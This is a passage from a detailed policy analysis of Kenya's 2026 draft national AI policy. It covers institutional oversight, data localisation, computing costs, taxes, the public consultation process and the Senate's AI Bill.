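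The declaration is only a framework. Individual ministries and agencies can use it to negotiate programmes with the company, and Kenyan law would govern any government data in those programmes. Diarra reports that the declaration was one of two cooperation papers from New York that week and that neither came with money.

The timing was awkward because Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report only days earlier, according to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026). AI companies publish threat reports describing how people have misused their models. A country can appear in one because the attackers or the victims were there, so a mention isn't necessarily a criticism of its government.

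The report probably didn't prompt the declaration, because Thigo had already met Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley by late July (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*). But the report does illustrate what Kenya could gain from cooperation on safety. A developer can see misuse of its model that no Kenyan agency would notice, so an agreement to pass on warnings about Kenyan targets would be valuable.

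Under the clause on safety and evaluation, the proposed institute could also get training, free use of models and perhaps early access to new ones. But Anthropic would then be helping a body that has to judge its products and those of its competitors. The institute could reduce this conflict of interest by accepting access but not money, seeking similar terms from other developers, and keeping the right to publish its findings without a company's approval.

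The declaration also shows why Kenya needs better coordination. Capital FM reports that the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary, the foreign ministry and "relevant government institutions" will guide the cooperation. The ICT ministry, which wrote the draft policy and would house its secretariat, isn't named as a lead. Unless the Cabinet committee or another body coordinates the two ministries, the foreign ministry could agree to a testing programme that doesn't fit the ICT ministry's plans for the institute.

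### Should the Council be independent?

CIPESA told the drafting committee that it was concerned about the Council's independence. According to Kambua, CIPESA wants the Council to have explicit authority to audit, obtain information and enforce compliance, and to report directly to Parliament. It also wants civil society seats on the steering committee, partly because the African Union's AI strategy and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics call for many kinds of organisations to take part in governance.

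The main argument for making the Council independent is that the government has conflicting roles. The ICT ministry wants to attract AI investment, and the government will be one of the country's largest users of AI. A Council that depended on the ministry for its staff and budget would find it hard to announce that the ministry's own system had wrongly refused thousands of people a service. Issaias and Khaoma report that the Cabinet Secretary would assess whether other countries' AI rules are adequate. This would also give the ministry considerable power over foreign companies.

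CIPESA's request for a power to obtain information is especially important because an auditor who has to rely on voluntary disclosure will mostly see the systems that work well.

The argument for leaving coordination with the ministry is largely practical. The ministry already exists, has staff who know the subject, and could start without waiting for an Act. Ogada reported that John Tanui, its principal secretary, presented the policy as a way to close gaps in coordination, governance and infrastructure. Closing those gaps involves persuading other ministries to share data and money, which a government department can do more easily than an outside watchdog.

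Kenya may also have too few specialists for another regulator. CIPESA itself asked the government to be realistic about what it can enforce. An independent Council with three technical staff might achieve less than a competent unit in the ministry. The ministry is also subject to scrutiny, because the constitution requires Cabinet secretaries to report regularly to Parliament on matters under their control, although those reports are less useful when the ministry is describing its own failures.

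CIPESA is right about oversight, but the Council the drafters describe is poorly suited to hold all the powers CIPESA wants. The Council would coordinate AI development across government and the private sector. If it could also audit and punish, it might help plan a hospital project one year and have to investigate it the next. It would also become the extra regulator that Techweez warned about, with some of the same powers as the data protection commissioner.

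Separating the two jobs would solve most of this. The ministry and the steering committee could coordinate, while the Council could stop promoting AI and become a watchdog, starting with the government's own systems. Existing regulators would keep supervising private companies, and the safety institute would provide evidence to all of them. The future Act would have to protect the Council's budget and make it hard for a minister to dismiss its members.

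CIPESA's other requests would cost little. A yearly report to Parliament needs only a few staff, and the government could add civil society seats to the steering committee without waiting for an Act. CEMCA's *Commonwealth of Learning's Kenya Student Community Makes Collective Submission* describes a memorandum of 11 August in which students asked for a student or youth representative on the Council. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes the new Africa Public Interest AI Council as an adviser to governments. That body could offer an outside view but would have no vote in Kenya.

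How the government fills the seats would matter as much as their number. If the ministry chose the representatives, it could pick organisations that depend on it for contracts or grants. Even KICTANet, an obvious candidate, would be supervising a policy it was paid to help produce. Civil society groups could instead elect their own representatives for fixed terms, with a rule that candidates disclose any money from the ministry, its donors or AI companies.

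## Control over data, cloud services and computing

Kenyan hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI depend heavily on foreign companies for models, chips and often data centres. The draft's theme of "sovereignty and strategic autonomy" is a response to this dependence. According to Techpoint Africa, the drafters use "sovereignty" to mean that Kenya should keep oversight of the data, computing and other resources that shape AI within its borders. They don't propose to cut the country off from foreign suppliers.

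### Why sovereignty has its own theme

The draft has themes for data and for infrastructure, but progress on those wouldn't necessarily give Kenya more control. A ministry could run its software on fast computers in Nairobi and still rely on a model that its American developer can withdraw or make more expensive. Issaias and Khaoma attribute the separate theme on control to concern about this kind of dependence, which they find at several levels. The table lists a possible problem and the most relevant proposal for each level.

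| Level | What could go wrong | Main proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | A foreign company controls access to Kenyan records | Keep sensitive datasets in the country |
| Cloud services | A provider closes an account or obeys a foreign government's order | Host critical systems in Kenya |
| Chips | Kenyan researchers and startups can't afford them | Share computing and seek tax relief |
| Models | Developers neglect Kenyan languages or withdraw a product | Build local language data and tools |

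Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing data commissioner, made a practical case for more local capacity in November 2026. She answered "yes and no" when asked whether Kenya had enough control over data that foreign companies hold, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Kenya has policies, but its reliance on outside technology weakens its position in negotiations, because a government that can't change suppliers has little reason to expect a better price or terms.

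Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya* goes further and calls foreign control of Kenyans' data "digital colonization". Kassait's argument is more useful for choosing what to build, because it suggests starting with the services Kenya would find hardest to replace.

### What would have to stay in Kenya

According to Issaias and Khaoma, data localisation rules would cover sensitive or strategic datasets and control their transfer abroad. A separate scheme would sort computing work into tiers. "Critical" systems would be hosted in Kenya, while less risky work would run on commercial or hybrid cloud services. A hybrid service keeps some of the work on local computers and sends the rest to a commercial provider.

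A county hospital might have work in every tier. Its patient records would probably have to stay in Kenya, while its public website could run anywhere. An AI tool that reads X-rays is harder to classify. The hospital could keep the named images in Nairobi and send copies without names to a model abroad. But if doctors relied on the tool in emergencies, officials might call it critical and require the model to run in Kenya too.

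These hosting tiers differ from the risk tiers for AI systems. A recruitment model could be high-risk because it might discriminate, yet nobody would be in danger if it went offline for a day. The national land registry might need domestic hosting even if it used no AI.

Ogada reports that the drafters also want Kenyan law to govern data generated in Kenya. A law can apply to a company's conduct wherever its servers are, so this doesn't require local storage. Local storage mainly makes the law easier to enforce, since a Kenyan court can order someone in Nairobi to hand over or delete a file.

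American law can require an American cloud company to produce data that it controls, even if the data is stored on a server in Nairobi. To prevent that, the drafters would need rules on who operates the servers or holds the encryption keys. It is unclear whether a foreign-owned data centre in Kenya would satisfy the hosting rule.

Kenyan operators already offer an alternative. Atlancis, a Nairobi technology company, built Servernah, a "sovereign cloud" that launched in June 2026. The Standard's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* includes a call for "managed interdependence", meaning local control of sensitive data and critical work, and continued cooperation with global companies. This aim is realistic because even a Kenyan-owned cloud needs imported chips.

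The word "critical" could still cover too much. CIPESA raised a similar objection to the data commissioner's draft guidance on emerging technologies, which restricts cloud systems tied to "the strategic interests of the state". Kambua reports that CIPESA warned the restriction could become a localisation rule in practice. CIPESA wants localisation only where a specific statute requires it. The AI policy would benefit from the same limit, because officials could otherwise describe almost any large database as strategic.

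### The draft National Data Governance Policy

The ICT ministry published a companion policy on data two months before the AI draft. The public had 11 days to comment, from 26 May to 5 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*.

The data policy mainly covers information that does not identify people, such as rainfall records or crop yields. *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* (Gichana, 2026) describes a register of public datasets, a gateway that government systems could use to exchange data, and licensed marketplaces where companies could obtain data. *Kenya Seeks to Monetize Public Data While Preserving Privacy Protections* (Njoya, 2026) reported that at least 1,000 datasets would go on a national platform within five years.

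The AI policy depends on much of this. For example, a startup that wanted to predict droughts would need past weather, soil and harvest records in compatible formats, as well as the computing to train a model on them. The data policy could supply the records, and the AI policy could supply the computing.

The data policy has its own localisation rule, which would require critical infrastructure and strategic economic data to remain in Kenya, while non-sensitive data could normally move freely, according to ACT's *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology on the Draft Final National* (2026). ACT is a trade group for app developers that also receives money from large technology companies, including Apple. The ministry should use the same definitions in both policies, or a dataset could be "strategic" under one and free to leave the country under the other.

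Selling access to public data is more controversial. The policy would exclude names and other direct identifiers, but HapaKenya's *Kenya's draft national data governance policy needs retooling to make it useful* (2026) warns that someone could identify patients by matching transit patterns with hospital admission times. It calls true anonymity "a myth", which is a fair warning about records of individual journeys but an exaggeration for data such as county rainfall totals. HapaKenya also points out that the draft has no heavy penalty for deliberately re-identifying people, which would be easy to add.

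Public distrust may be a bigger obstacle to the data marketplace than the technology. Kenyan courts blocked an arrangement that tied American aid to sharing anonymised health data, according to the Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data. But at what cost?* The ministry could start with weather, map and price data, and add health data only after it has tested its safeguards.

The data policy would also create a National Data Governance and Emerging Technologies Council, whose work would probably overlap with the AI Council's. A company training a medical model might have to consult both councils and the data commissioner. One council with a data committee would be simpler.

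### Could Kenya afford the computing?

The draft policy proposes a National AI Compute Access Programme that would give startups, researchers and public bodies affordable use of shared computers. Techpoint Africa also reports plans to train Kenyans to maintain and repair the equipment. The published accounts give no number of chips, price for users or budget.

The comparison below is a rough estimate of what a modest programme might cost. It assumes the government buys 1,000 advanced AI chips at $45,000 each, including servers and networking, and uses them for four years. With cooling, they might draw 1.5 megawatts (MW). The estimate uses an electricity price of 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a foreign rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour. It leaves out the cost of staff and the building.

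| | Buy 1,000 chips | Rent as needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upfront cost | $45 million | None |
| Yearly cost if always busy | About $13 million | About $22 million |
| Yearly cost if busy half the time | About $13 million | About $11 million |

On these assumptions, buying chips would be cheaper only if users kept them busy more than about 60% of the time. New public clusters can fall short of that, because researchers need training and prepared data before they can use that much computing. The government could begin with vouchers for commercial cloud services, measure the demand, and buy chips later. Vouchers would do less for sovereignty but would waste less money if few people applied.

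The purchase would cost about Sh5.8 billion, compared with about Sh76 billion for digital infrastructure in the most cited estimate for the Strategy. The government has no dedicated AI budget to pay for either.

Existing data centres could probably house the chips. The operator iXAfrica opened its Nairobi site with about 4.5 MW of capacity, and the cluster would need roughly a third of that. Its chief executive, Snehar Shah, argues in an article on allAfrica that organisations' own server rooms cost more and are less efficient than large shared centres. Shah sells space in such a centre, but his argument is sound for government too. Renting space would also be quicker than putting up a building for one cluster.

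Electricity would matter much more for the larger ambition of making Kenya Africa's hub for green data centres. Techpoint Africa reports that the drafters are relying on Kenya's geothermal power, which it ranks sixth in the world. Kenya has just under 1,000 MW of geothermal capacity, which already produces around two-fifths of its electricity. A 1.5 MW cluster would use less than 0.2% of that capacity, but a 100 MW data centre would use about a tenth. Kenya sometimes has spare geothermal power at night, but a data centre also runs through the evening, when households need the most electricity, so a hub would require new power stations.

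The Greek firm Amaco Energy Group wants to build a $1.5 billion (Sh194 billion) data centre in Mombasa that would run on liquefied natural gas instead of grid electricity, according to *Kenya tops the world in AI*, an opinion article in The Standard. The project would cost more than the entire Strategy, which is estimated at Sh152 billion. It would also add computing capacity without using the clean electricity that is supposed to be Kenya's advantage.

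### Tax relief on chips

Kenya wants the East African Community (EAC), a regional bloc with a common customs tariff, to classify graphics processors and other AI chips as educational equipment. Techpoint Africa describes this as a way to lower costs for startups and academic researchers.

The saving may be smaller than it sounds because computers generally already enter the EAC free of customs duty. Much of the remaining tax is Kenya's own, chiefly value added tax (VAT) at 16%. On $30 million of chips, VAT would come to $4.8 million. Parliament could remove it without the agreement of Kenya's neighbours. Companies registered for VAT can usually reclaim it, so removing it would probably help universities more than established firms.

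The label "educational equipment" also fits a university better than a startup that trains a commercial model. Unless the agreement explicitly covers commercial buyers, customs officers could reasonably charge them the ordinary rate. Duty relief also does not help the many startups that rent computing instead of importing chips.

### Kiswahili and other African languages

The proposed National African Languages and Voice AI Programme would build "data commons" for Kiswahili and Kenya's indigenous languages. These are shared collections of text and recordings with rules on who may use them. Developers could use the recordings to train speech recognition software and build services such as a telephone line that answers farmers' questions in Dholuo.

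This programme may be the cheapest way for Kenya to reduce its dependence on foreign models. If it collected 500 hours of speech in each of 40 languages, it would have 20,000 hours in total. If each hour took six hours to transcribe and check, the work would take 120,000 hours and, at $5 an hour, cost $600,000 in wages. That is little more than 1% of the $45 million cost of the chips in the earlier example. Management, recording equipment and payments to speakers would raise the total, but probably not close to the cost of the chips.

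Foreign developers have less reason to pay for this work, especially in languages with few speakers. The recordings would also keep their value longer than computer chips, since developers could use the same data to train successive models.

It is hard to decide who may use the collection. If anyone can download it, large foreign companies can improve their products without paying the communities that supplied the recordings, but overly strict access may shut out Kenyan startups too. The programme could let local researchers and small companies use the data for free and charge large companies, with part of the income going to the communities. Someone would have to check the licences, and a company that secretly trained a model on the data would be hard to catch.

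### Did the Finance Act raise software costs by 25%?

Kenyan companies that buy technology abroad have to withhold part of any royalty payment and send it to the tax authority. Ngugi (2026), in *Finance Act 2026 Increases Software and Cloud Service Costs by 25%*, reported that the Act had widened the definition of a royalty to cover all software.

The software rule comes from Parliament of Kenya's *The Tax Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024), which classed fees for software licences, development, training, maintenance and support as royalties. Rödl & Partner's *Newsflash Kenya* (2025) gives the starting date as 27 December 2024, a year and a half before the 2026 Act took effect.

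Tax advisers disagree about what the 2026 Act added. KPMG (2026) describes a broader definition that covers software and digital platforms. In *Kenya Finance Act 2026*, EY expects the wording on payment networks to cover access to digital platforms too. ALN Kenya's narrower reading is more convincing because it follows the text. In *Analysis of the Tax Changes Introduced by the Finance Act, 2026* (2026), ALN Kenya quotes the new wording, which covers a "proprietary digital payment card network or platform", and explains that the original Bill was broader. Parliament also dropped a clause on payments for distributing software, according to PwC's *Highlights of the Finance Act, 2026* (2026).

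The 25% figure is probably a worst case for a foreign purchase. The withholding rate for non-residents is 20%, so if an American supplier insists on receiving $100 after tax, the Kenyan buyer has to pay $125, of which $25 is tax. The increase would be about 11% if a tax treaty reduced the rate to 10%, and zero if the supplier accepted $80 after tax.

The tax may also not cover every cloud service. A subscription to an accounting program looks like payment for software, but renting a bare server doesn't. The tax authority might still treat the rent as a royalty, because the 2024 definition also covers the use of "industrial, commercial or scientific equipment". A startup would need advice on its own contract.

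For a startup that bears the full tax, foreign computing costs 25% more. In the earlier comparison, buying chips would then become worthwhile at about 48% use, down from 60%. The tax therefore favours local computing, but until Kenya has enough of it, the tax mostly raises costs for the startups the policy is meant to help.

### What localisation could cost startups and exporters

ACT told the ministry that localisation raises prices, weakens cybersecurity and deters investment "without producing measurable gains". It gave no figures for these effects, and some of its backers would lose business if Kenya required local hosting. Its point about small companies is still persuasive, because a startup with customers in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania can serve all three from one cloud account. If each country required local servers, the startup would have to pay for and secure three systems.

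Kenya has made commitments that weigh against broad data localisation. ACT cites the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, which promotes data flows between African countries and restricts unjustified localisation. The data policy's international experts also advised against overly restrictive rules. ACT would limit any localisation requirement to core state functions and let companies keep a required local copy with a cloud provider.

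That limit is sensible for ordinary commerce, but ACT's proposal that healthcare should not count as strategic by default needs an exception. A clinic's appointment reminders can run on servers abroad, but a national system that hospitals rely on to retrieve patients' records in an emergency should keep working if an undersea cable fails. The test should be how much damage an outage or a foreign order would cause, whatever the system's sector.

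### Data talks with Europe and the United States

Kenya's negotiations with the EU offer another way to protect data, without requiring it to be stored in Kenya. On 16 November 2026 the two sides announced the end of two years of technical talks on mutual "adequacy", according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Each would recognise the other's data protection as good enough for personal data to move between them without additional safeguards. Both still have to adopt formal decisions, so the arrangement isn't yet in force.

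Kenya would be the first African country with a mutual arrangement of this kind. Outsourcing companies could benefit most. Under an adequacy decision, a German insurer that wanted a call centre in Nairobi to handle its claims would no longer need special contract terms to send customers' data there. But if the call centre then pasted those details into an American chatbot, it would have to follow the rules for sending European data to a third country.

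Vellum's *Kenya Unveils Plans for a National Data Governance Policy* links Kenya's interest in cross-border data flows to a move away from restrictive localisation. Localisation can coexist with EU adequacy. For example, Kenya could keep its voter register in the country while a bank exchanged customer records with its Paris office. A broad localisation rule would be harder to reconcile with adequacy, because Europeans might find that data could enter Kenya easily but not leave.

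The United States has different priorities. According to ACT, American negotiators want open data flows and no forced localisation, and Kenya needs their goodwill as it seeks lasting trade preferences. *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenyan officials met a delegation from the US embassy and the American Chamber of Commerce in Nairobi in July 2026 to discuss topics including the "alignment" of data governance.

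European negotiators care more about how well companies protect personal data, while the American side, according to ACT, cares more about whether data can move across borders. Kenya can probably satisfy both if it enforces its privacy law well and publishes a short list of data that must stay in the country. It would find that harder if the final policy left "critical" and "strategic" undefined and let a minister extend them at any time.

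### Energy and water reporting

More domestic computing would bring more of AI's environmental impact to Kenya. When a Kenyan company uses a model hosted in Ireland, the servers use Irish electricity and water. Moving that work to Mombasa or Naivasha would shift this demand to the local grid and water supply.

Techpoint Africa reports that the drafters want to plan computing together with energy and water. Kambua reports that CIPESA asked for independent checks on environmental disclosures. These are especially important for data centres, because without them a company could advertise its renewable electricity and leave out the diesel its backup generators burn.

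Companies should have to report energy and water use together, because saving one can mean using more of the other. Many cooling systems evaporate water, which uses less electricity than some dry systems. A data centre could therefore look efficient on its electricity bill while taking a lot of water from a dry area. Monthly figures would be more useful than a yearly total, because a litre taken during a drought affects neighbours more than one taken in the rainy season.

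The Mombasa project shows why an auditor would need access to the site to read the company's own meters. Because the centre would generate its own power, its electricity use wouldn't appear in the national utility's records. Nor would water from a private borehole. According to The Standard's article, the promoters have not addressed water, although large data centres can use millions of litres a day. The government could make such access a condition of planning permission or of any tax relief, without waiting for an AI Act.

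## How the public was consulted

The public first saw the draft policy in July 2026, after the committee had done most of the writing. Before then, the organisers had gathered views at sector roundtables, and the ministry had opened a national dialogue on AI. Little of what people told them is on record, so it is hard to trace any part of the draft to a member of the public.

### Roundtables and a national dialogue

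iAfrica reported that the organisers scheduled the roundtables for February 2026 and planned to hear from academia, civil society, the media, the private sector and government. At least some sessions probably took place on time. CIPIT cites two KICTANet posts about the policy from 12 and 16 February, and the earlier one's title ends in "Government Perspectives", which suggests officials had already given their views.

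The fullest account, in Khusoko, describes a session with government, the private sector and the tech community. It gives the day only as a Wednesday, so the session may have taken place in February, as planned, or in March. One speaker complained that every health startup has to spend scarce money on collecting and cleaning its own data. Another compared public datasets to roads, which the government has to build before anyone can develop the land beside them.

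Speakers also wanted AI faculties at universities and asked who would use Kenyan AI products. Some brought up the energy and water that large computers use and the electronic waste they create. Officials thought private companies should lead the financing, and the organisers planned another roundtable to discuss investment.

Several of these subjects reappear in the draft, including skills and environmental sustainability. They may not have come from the roundtable, because the Strategy had already covered some of them. Data workers' conditions don't appear in Khusoko's account, but the draft has detailed standards for them. Those standards may have come from another session or from KICTANet, which has links to research on content moderators.

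On 9 March the ministry opened the national dialogue to gather public input on how Kenya should govern AI, according to Digital Policy Alert. No attendance list or summary has been found, so outsiders can't tell who took part or what they asked for. The participants had no published draft to respond to.

### What a commenter had to do

John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary, opened the written consultation in Nairobi on Tuesday 21 July, according to ITWeb's *Kenya seeks public input on AI policy* (2026). Kenya's State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy (2026) posted the notice online the same day. Submissions were due by 4 August, ten working days later.

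The ministry's call for comments set out the procedure:

1. Download the draft from the ministry's website.
2. Find the relevant section and copy out the exact wording of the provision.
3. Write the exact wording that should replace it.
4. Give a reason for the change.
5. Email the completed template to the ministry, or send a paper copy to its offices in Nairobi.

Capital FM also mentioned an online public participation platform, but the ministry didn't list one in its notice.

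Suppose a content moderator thought the draft should limit how long she has to watch violent videos. Her completed template might have looked like this, with invented wording for the provision:

| Section | Provision | Proposed amendment | Rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards for data workers | "Employers shall protect workers from prolonged exposure to disturbing material." | "Employers shall not assign a worker more than two hours of disturbing material in a day." | "Prolonged" has no agreed meaning, so an employer could call six hours acceptable. |

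This comment is useful because the drafters could paste it straight into the policy. But to write it, she would have had to find the right section of a long document and rewrite a complaint about her job as a rule.

The template is even harder to use for commenting on a topic the drafters left out. A voter worried about AI in election campaigns may have found no provision to quote. She could have proposed a new paragraph, but the ministry didn't explain where to put one or say whether it would read an ordinary letter.

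### Who could manage it in two weeks?

Law firms, trade associations, large companies and campaign groups with policy staff could have met the deadline, because their staff review drafts like this as part of their jobs and often already have a view on the subject. A farmers' cooperative would first have had to hear about the consultation, then find someone to explain the text, hold a meeting and agree on the wording of its response.

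Many people also heard about the consultation late. William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary, invited "every citizen" to take part, but Capital FM published his appeal on 28 July, a week before the deadline. The Kenyan students who wanted a seat on the AI Council dated their memorandum 11 August, a week after the deadline. The date suggests that two weeks is short for any group that has to agree on a joint position, though the students may just have started late.

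The ministry had allowed even less time, 11 days, for comments on its draft data governance policy in May and June. Short consultations therefore seem to be its usual practice rather than a sign that it wanted to rush this policy past critics.

Language was another obstacle. The ministry wrote its notice in English and didn't mention a version of the draft in Kiswahili or any other language, though one may exist. Kiswahili is an official language under Article 7 of the constitution, and the draft itself promises to build AI tools for Kiswahili and indigenous languages. Kambua reported that CIPESA's submission asked for accessible language and processes.

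The ministry had made it easier for people to contribute to the Strategy by running an online survey and focus groups. People can answer a survey question without reading a draft. No similar survey has been reported for the policy.

### What the courts require

The constitutional duty to consult the public rests on Article 10 and on Article 232, which lists the people's involvement in policymaking among the values of the public service. The courts look at how officials carry out a consultation as well as whether they announce one, so ITWeb's report that this one "fulfils" the requirement could not have been confirmed on the opening day.

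In *Robert Gakuru v Governor Kiambu County* (2014), the High Court struck down a county's finance law because the county hadn't properly involved the public. Justice George Odunga wrote that officials could not just "tweet" a message and leave interested people to search for it. He suggested that they use places of worship, public meetings and radio stations that broadcast in local languages.

The leading judgment is the Supreme Court's in *British American Tobacco Kenya v Cabinet Secretary for the Ministry of Health* (2019). The company argued that the health ministry had consulted too little before making tobacco regulations, and it lost. The judges held that participation must be real and not a formality, and listed what it normally involves:

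- reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to comment, which depend on the circumstances;
- a subject that the public can understand, with a clear and simple way to take part;
- inclusive and effective representation;
- a public that is able to engage, which means that officials must first explain the subject.

The judges also accepted that written comments can be enough without oral hearings, and that a process isn't invalid just because someone was not heard.

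By this test, the ICT ministry would probably defeat a claim that it had held no real consultation, because it published the draft, gave notice, accepted comments by email and post, and had held meetings beforehand. A challenge to the quality of the process would have a better chance. Two weeks is short for a policy that covers the whole economy, and a form that asks for replacement wording is not "simple" for most people.

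The national dialogue could be the ministry's best defence. If officials used it to explain AI to people around the country, it would count towards the duty to inform the public first. The ministry would need records to prove that, so it has good reason to publish them.

### Why the Senate could cancel transport rules but not this policy

The Senate can annul an agency's regulations if the agency consults the public poorly. On 8 September 2026 it annulled three sets of regulations from the National Transport and Safety Authority for lack of public participation, Capital FM reported. They covered school bus safety equipment, vehicle inspections and commercial vehicle operations. Opponents had also accused the authority of acting without a clear legal mandate.

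The authority submitted the regulations to the Senate on 10 June, but they failed three months later. If it still wants stricter rules for school buses, it will have to start again.

The Senate used section 18 of the Statutory Instruments Act, which applies to rules that officials make under a power in an Act of Parliament. The AI policy is not such a rule, so senators couldn't annul it that way. An opponent would have to argue in the High Court that the ministry had breached the constitution.

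A judge could set the policy aside or order a new consultation. But the policy can't be used to fine anyone, so an opponent would find it harder to show that it caused harm. The ministry could also repeat the consultation in a few months, probably at less cost than a long court case.

Regulations under a future AI Act would be as vulnerable to annulment as the transport rules. For example, if the ministry required independent audits without consulting anyone on the details, the Senate could annul the requirement after companies had hired auditors. The ministry couldn't rely on the comments from July 2026, because nobody had seen the regulations then. Article 118 of the constitution would also require Parliament to involve the public when it considered the Act itself.

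### Which submissions are public?

Only two submissions on the draft policy appear to be publicly known, one from CIPESA and one from the students. Other documents are easy to mistake for comments on the policy but address different proposals. Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026) is about the lack of protection for children in the AI Bill, and the trade group ACT commented on the data governance policy.

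| Who commented | Date | Document it addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIPESA | August 2026 | Draft AI policy |
| Students in a Commonwealth of Learning community | 11 August 2026 | Draft AI policy |
| Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network | 5 May 2026 | AI Bill |
| ACT | 2026 | Draft data governance policy |

The committee almost certainly received more than two submissions. Companies often send their comments privately, and the ministry hasn't reported how many submissions arrived or who wrote them. If a foreign cloud provider asked for weaker hosting rules, Kenyans would have no way of knowing. The ministry could fix this by publishing every submission with private individuals' contact details removed.

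### Has the ministry replied?

There is no sign that the ministry had answered the comments or issued a revised text by early December 2026. At a meeting that Kimaiyo reported on 10 September, Emmanuel Kata, the secretary of the ICT Security Directorate, said the policy was at the "draft validation stage". He said public participation would begin once the principal secretary and the Cabinet Secretary had approved the draft, even though both men had publicly asked for comments in July.

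Kata may have been describing a second round of consultation on a revised draft. That seems the most natural explanation for "validation" in September, but the ministry hasn't announced a second round. The reporter may also have misunderstood Kata, or Kata may have given an out-of-date account of the process.

The ministry probably has no legal duty to answer each comment. In 2024 the Court of Appeal faulted Parliament for not explaining why it had rejected the public's proposals on a finance law. The Supreme Court overturned that finding the same year because it found no express duty to give reasons. The case was about Parliament, but a ministry could make the same argument.

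Commenters had to put each proposal in its own row, so officials could still reply with little extra work by adding a column that records whether they accepted it and why. That would also let CIPESA and others see whether the committee had understood their points.

### Would open meetings have produced anything useful?

The strongest argument for a technical process is that it gives the drafters comments they can use. If a hundred people write that "AI must be safe", that doesn't help anyone set a deadline for companies to report accidents. The policy was also late by July, and a longer consultation would have delayed it further.

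Laban Ayiro, the vice chancellor of Daystar University, made a similar argument at the September meeting. He called for a structured consultation with "the right audience at the table", warning that "a hall of people who lack knowledge in AI" would give "obvious answers". That audience would presumably include Ayiro himself, since his university wants a larger role in AI research.

Ayiro is right that people can't give useful answers to vague questions, but officials can ask more specific ones. Suppose a delivery app's software locks a motorcycle courier out of his account by mistake. He may know nothing about machine learning, but he can tell the drafters how many days his family can manage without his income. His answer would help them set a deadline for human review of automated decisions, which the published accounts of the draft don't mention.

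Under the Supreme Court's test, officials are also supposed to explain AI to people who don't know enough about it to comment, and that lack of knowledge is a poor reason to leave them out. Later consultations on an Act and its regulations would give people another chance to comment, but by then the government would already have settled on its main institutions and its approach to risk.

If the ministry holds a second round of consultation, it could seek the views of both experts and the general public. It could keep the template for organisations and give them at least a month to respond. For everyone else, it could ask about ten concrete questions in Kiswahili and English, explain them on local radio, and accept answers by text message.

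## The AI Bill and the recommendation to wait for the policy

Karen Nyamu, a senator nominated by her party, published the AI Bill on 19 February 2026, five months before the public saw the draft policy. Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, reported that Nyamu wanted to close gaps in existing laws by creating a dedicated regulator. A Senate committee has since advised the Senate to drop the Bill and wait for a national policy.

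The law firm Oraro has published nearly all of the Bill's clauses with its comments, and the Kenyan Senate's *Bill Digest* summarises the clauses in plain language. Some press reports describe a public body and a type of fine that neither document mentions.

### The four risk classes

The Bill would create an AI Commissioner to classify AI systems by risk. The Cabinet Secretary for ICT would define the classes in regulations.

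| Class | Description in the Bill | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Systems that pose severe threats | A ban, unless regulations allow an exception |
| High | Systems used in critical sectors | Assessments, records and annual reports |
| Limited | Systems with moderate risks | Only the duties that apply to all AI systems |
| Minimal | Systems with negligible risks | Only the duties that apply to all AI systems |

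The Bill doesn't name any system it would ban. The EU's AI Act, which partly inspired it, lists its bans in the law itself, including certain kinds of social scoring. Under the Bill, a minister could ban live face recognition by regulation and then exempt the police, without asking Parliament to pass a new Act.

The Bill also defines "high-risk" in two ways. Clause 2 applies the term to systems that pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or welfare. Clause 25 applies it to systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, finance, security, education, agriculture, employment and public administration. Software that plans a hospital's lunch menu would be high-risk under clause 25 but not under clause 2. The draft policy also relies on risk tiers, so its future Act would need a clearer definition.

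### The AI Commissioner

The Commissioner's office could inspect premises, demand records, investigate complaints, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. It would also set standards, run regulatory sandboxes and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Filling the post would take four steps:

1. The Public Service Commission, which recruits senior officials, invites applications within seven days of learning of a vacancy.
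2. Within 21 days of receiving the applications, it publishes the names, interviews a shortlist and sends the President three candidates in order of merit.
3. The President nominates a Commissioner.
4. Parliament approves or rejects the nominee.

Candidates for Commissioner would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management. Very few Kenyans have worked in AI governance for that long, but experience in data protection or technology policy would also count. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once.

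The Bill's rules on dismissal weaken the office's stated independence. The Public Service Commission would investigate a complaint against the Commissioner and report to the Cabinet Secretary who runs the ICT ministry, who would then advise the President. A Commissioner auditing one of the ministry's systems would therefore know that the Cabinet Secretary had a say in any dismissal. Oraro thinks the clause protects the Commissioner from arbitrary removal if the government applies it well.

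A ten-member advisory committee would include two people nominated by county governors, one person from private companies and one from civil society. The private sector seat is in the Bill's text, but the digest leaves it out. The Commissioner would both chair the committee and receive its advice.

The Bill would give Kenya one new regulator, the Commissioner, and a committee to advise it, which is less bureaucracy than two reports suggest. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) and Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026) both describe a further body, an "Artificial Intelligence Authority", that the Bill does not contain. Ngugi says this authority would set standards and run sandboxes, but the Bill gives both jobs to the Commissioner.

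### Duties on high-risk systems and on everyone else

A company that supplied or deployed a high-risk system would have to:

- assess its risks and its effect on human rights before deployment;
- reduce the risks, including through human oversight;
- make its decisions traceable and explainable;
- keep records of input data, training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years;
- make it accurate and secure;
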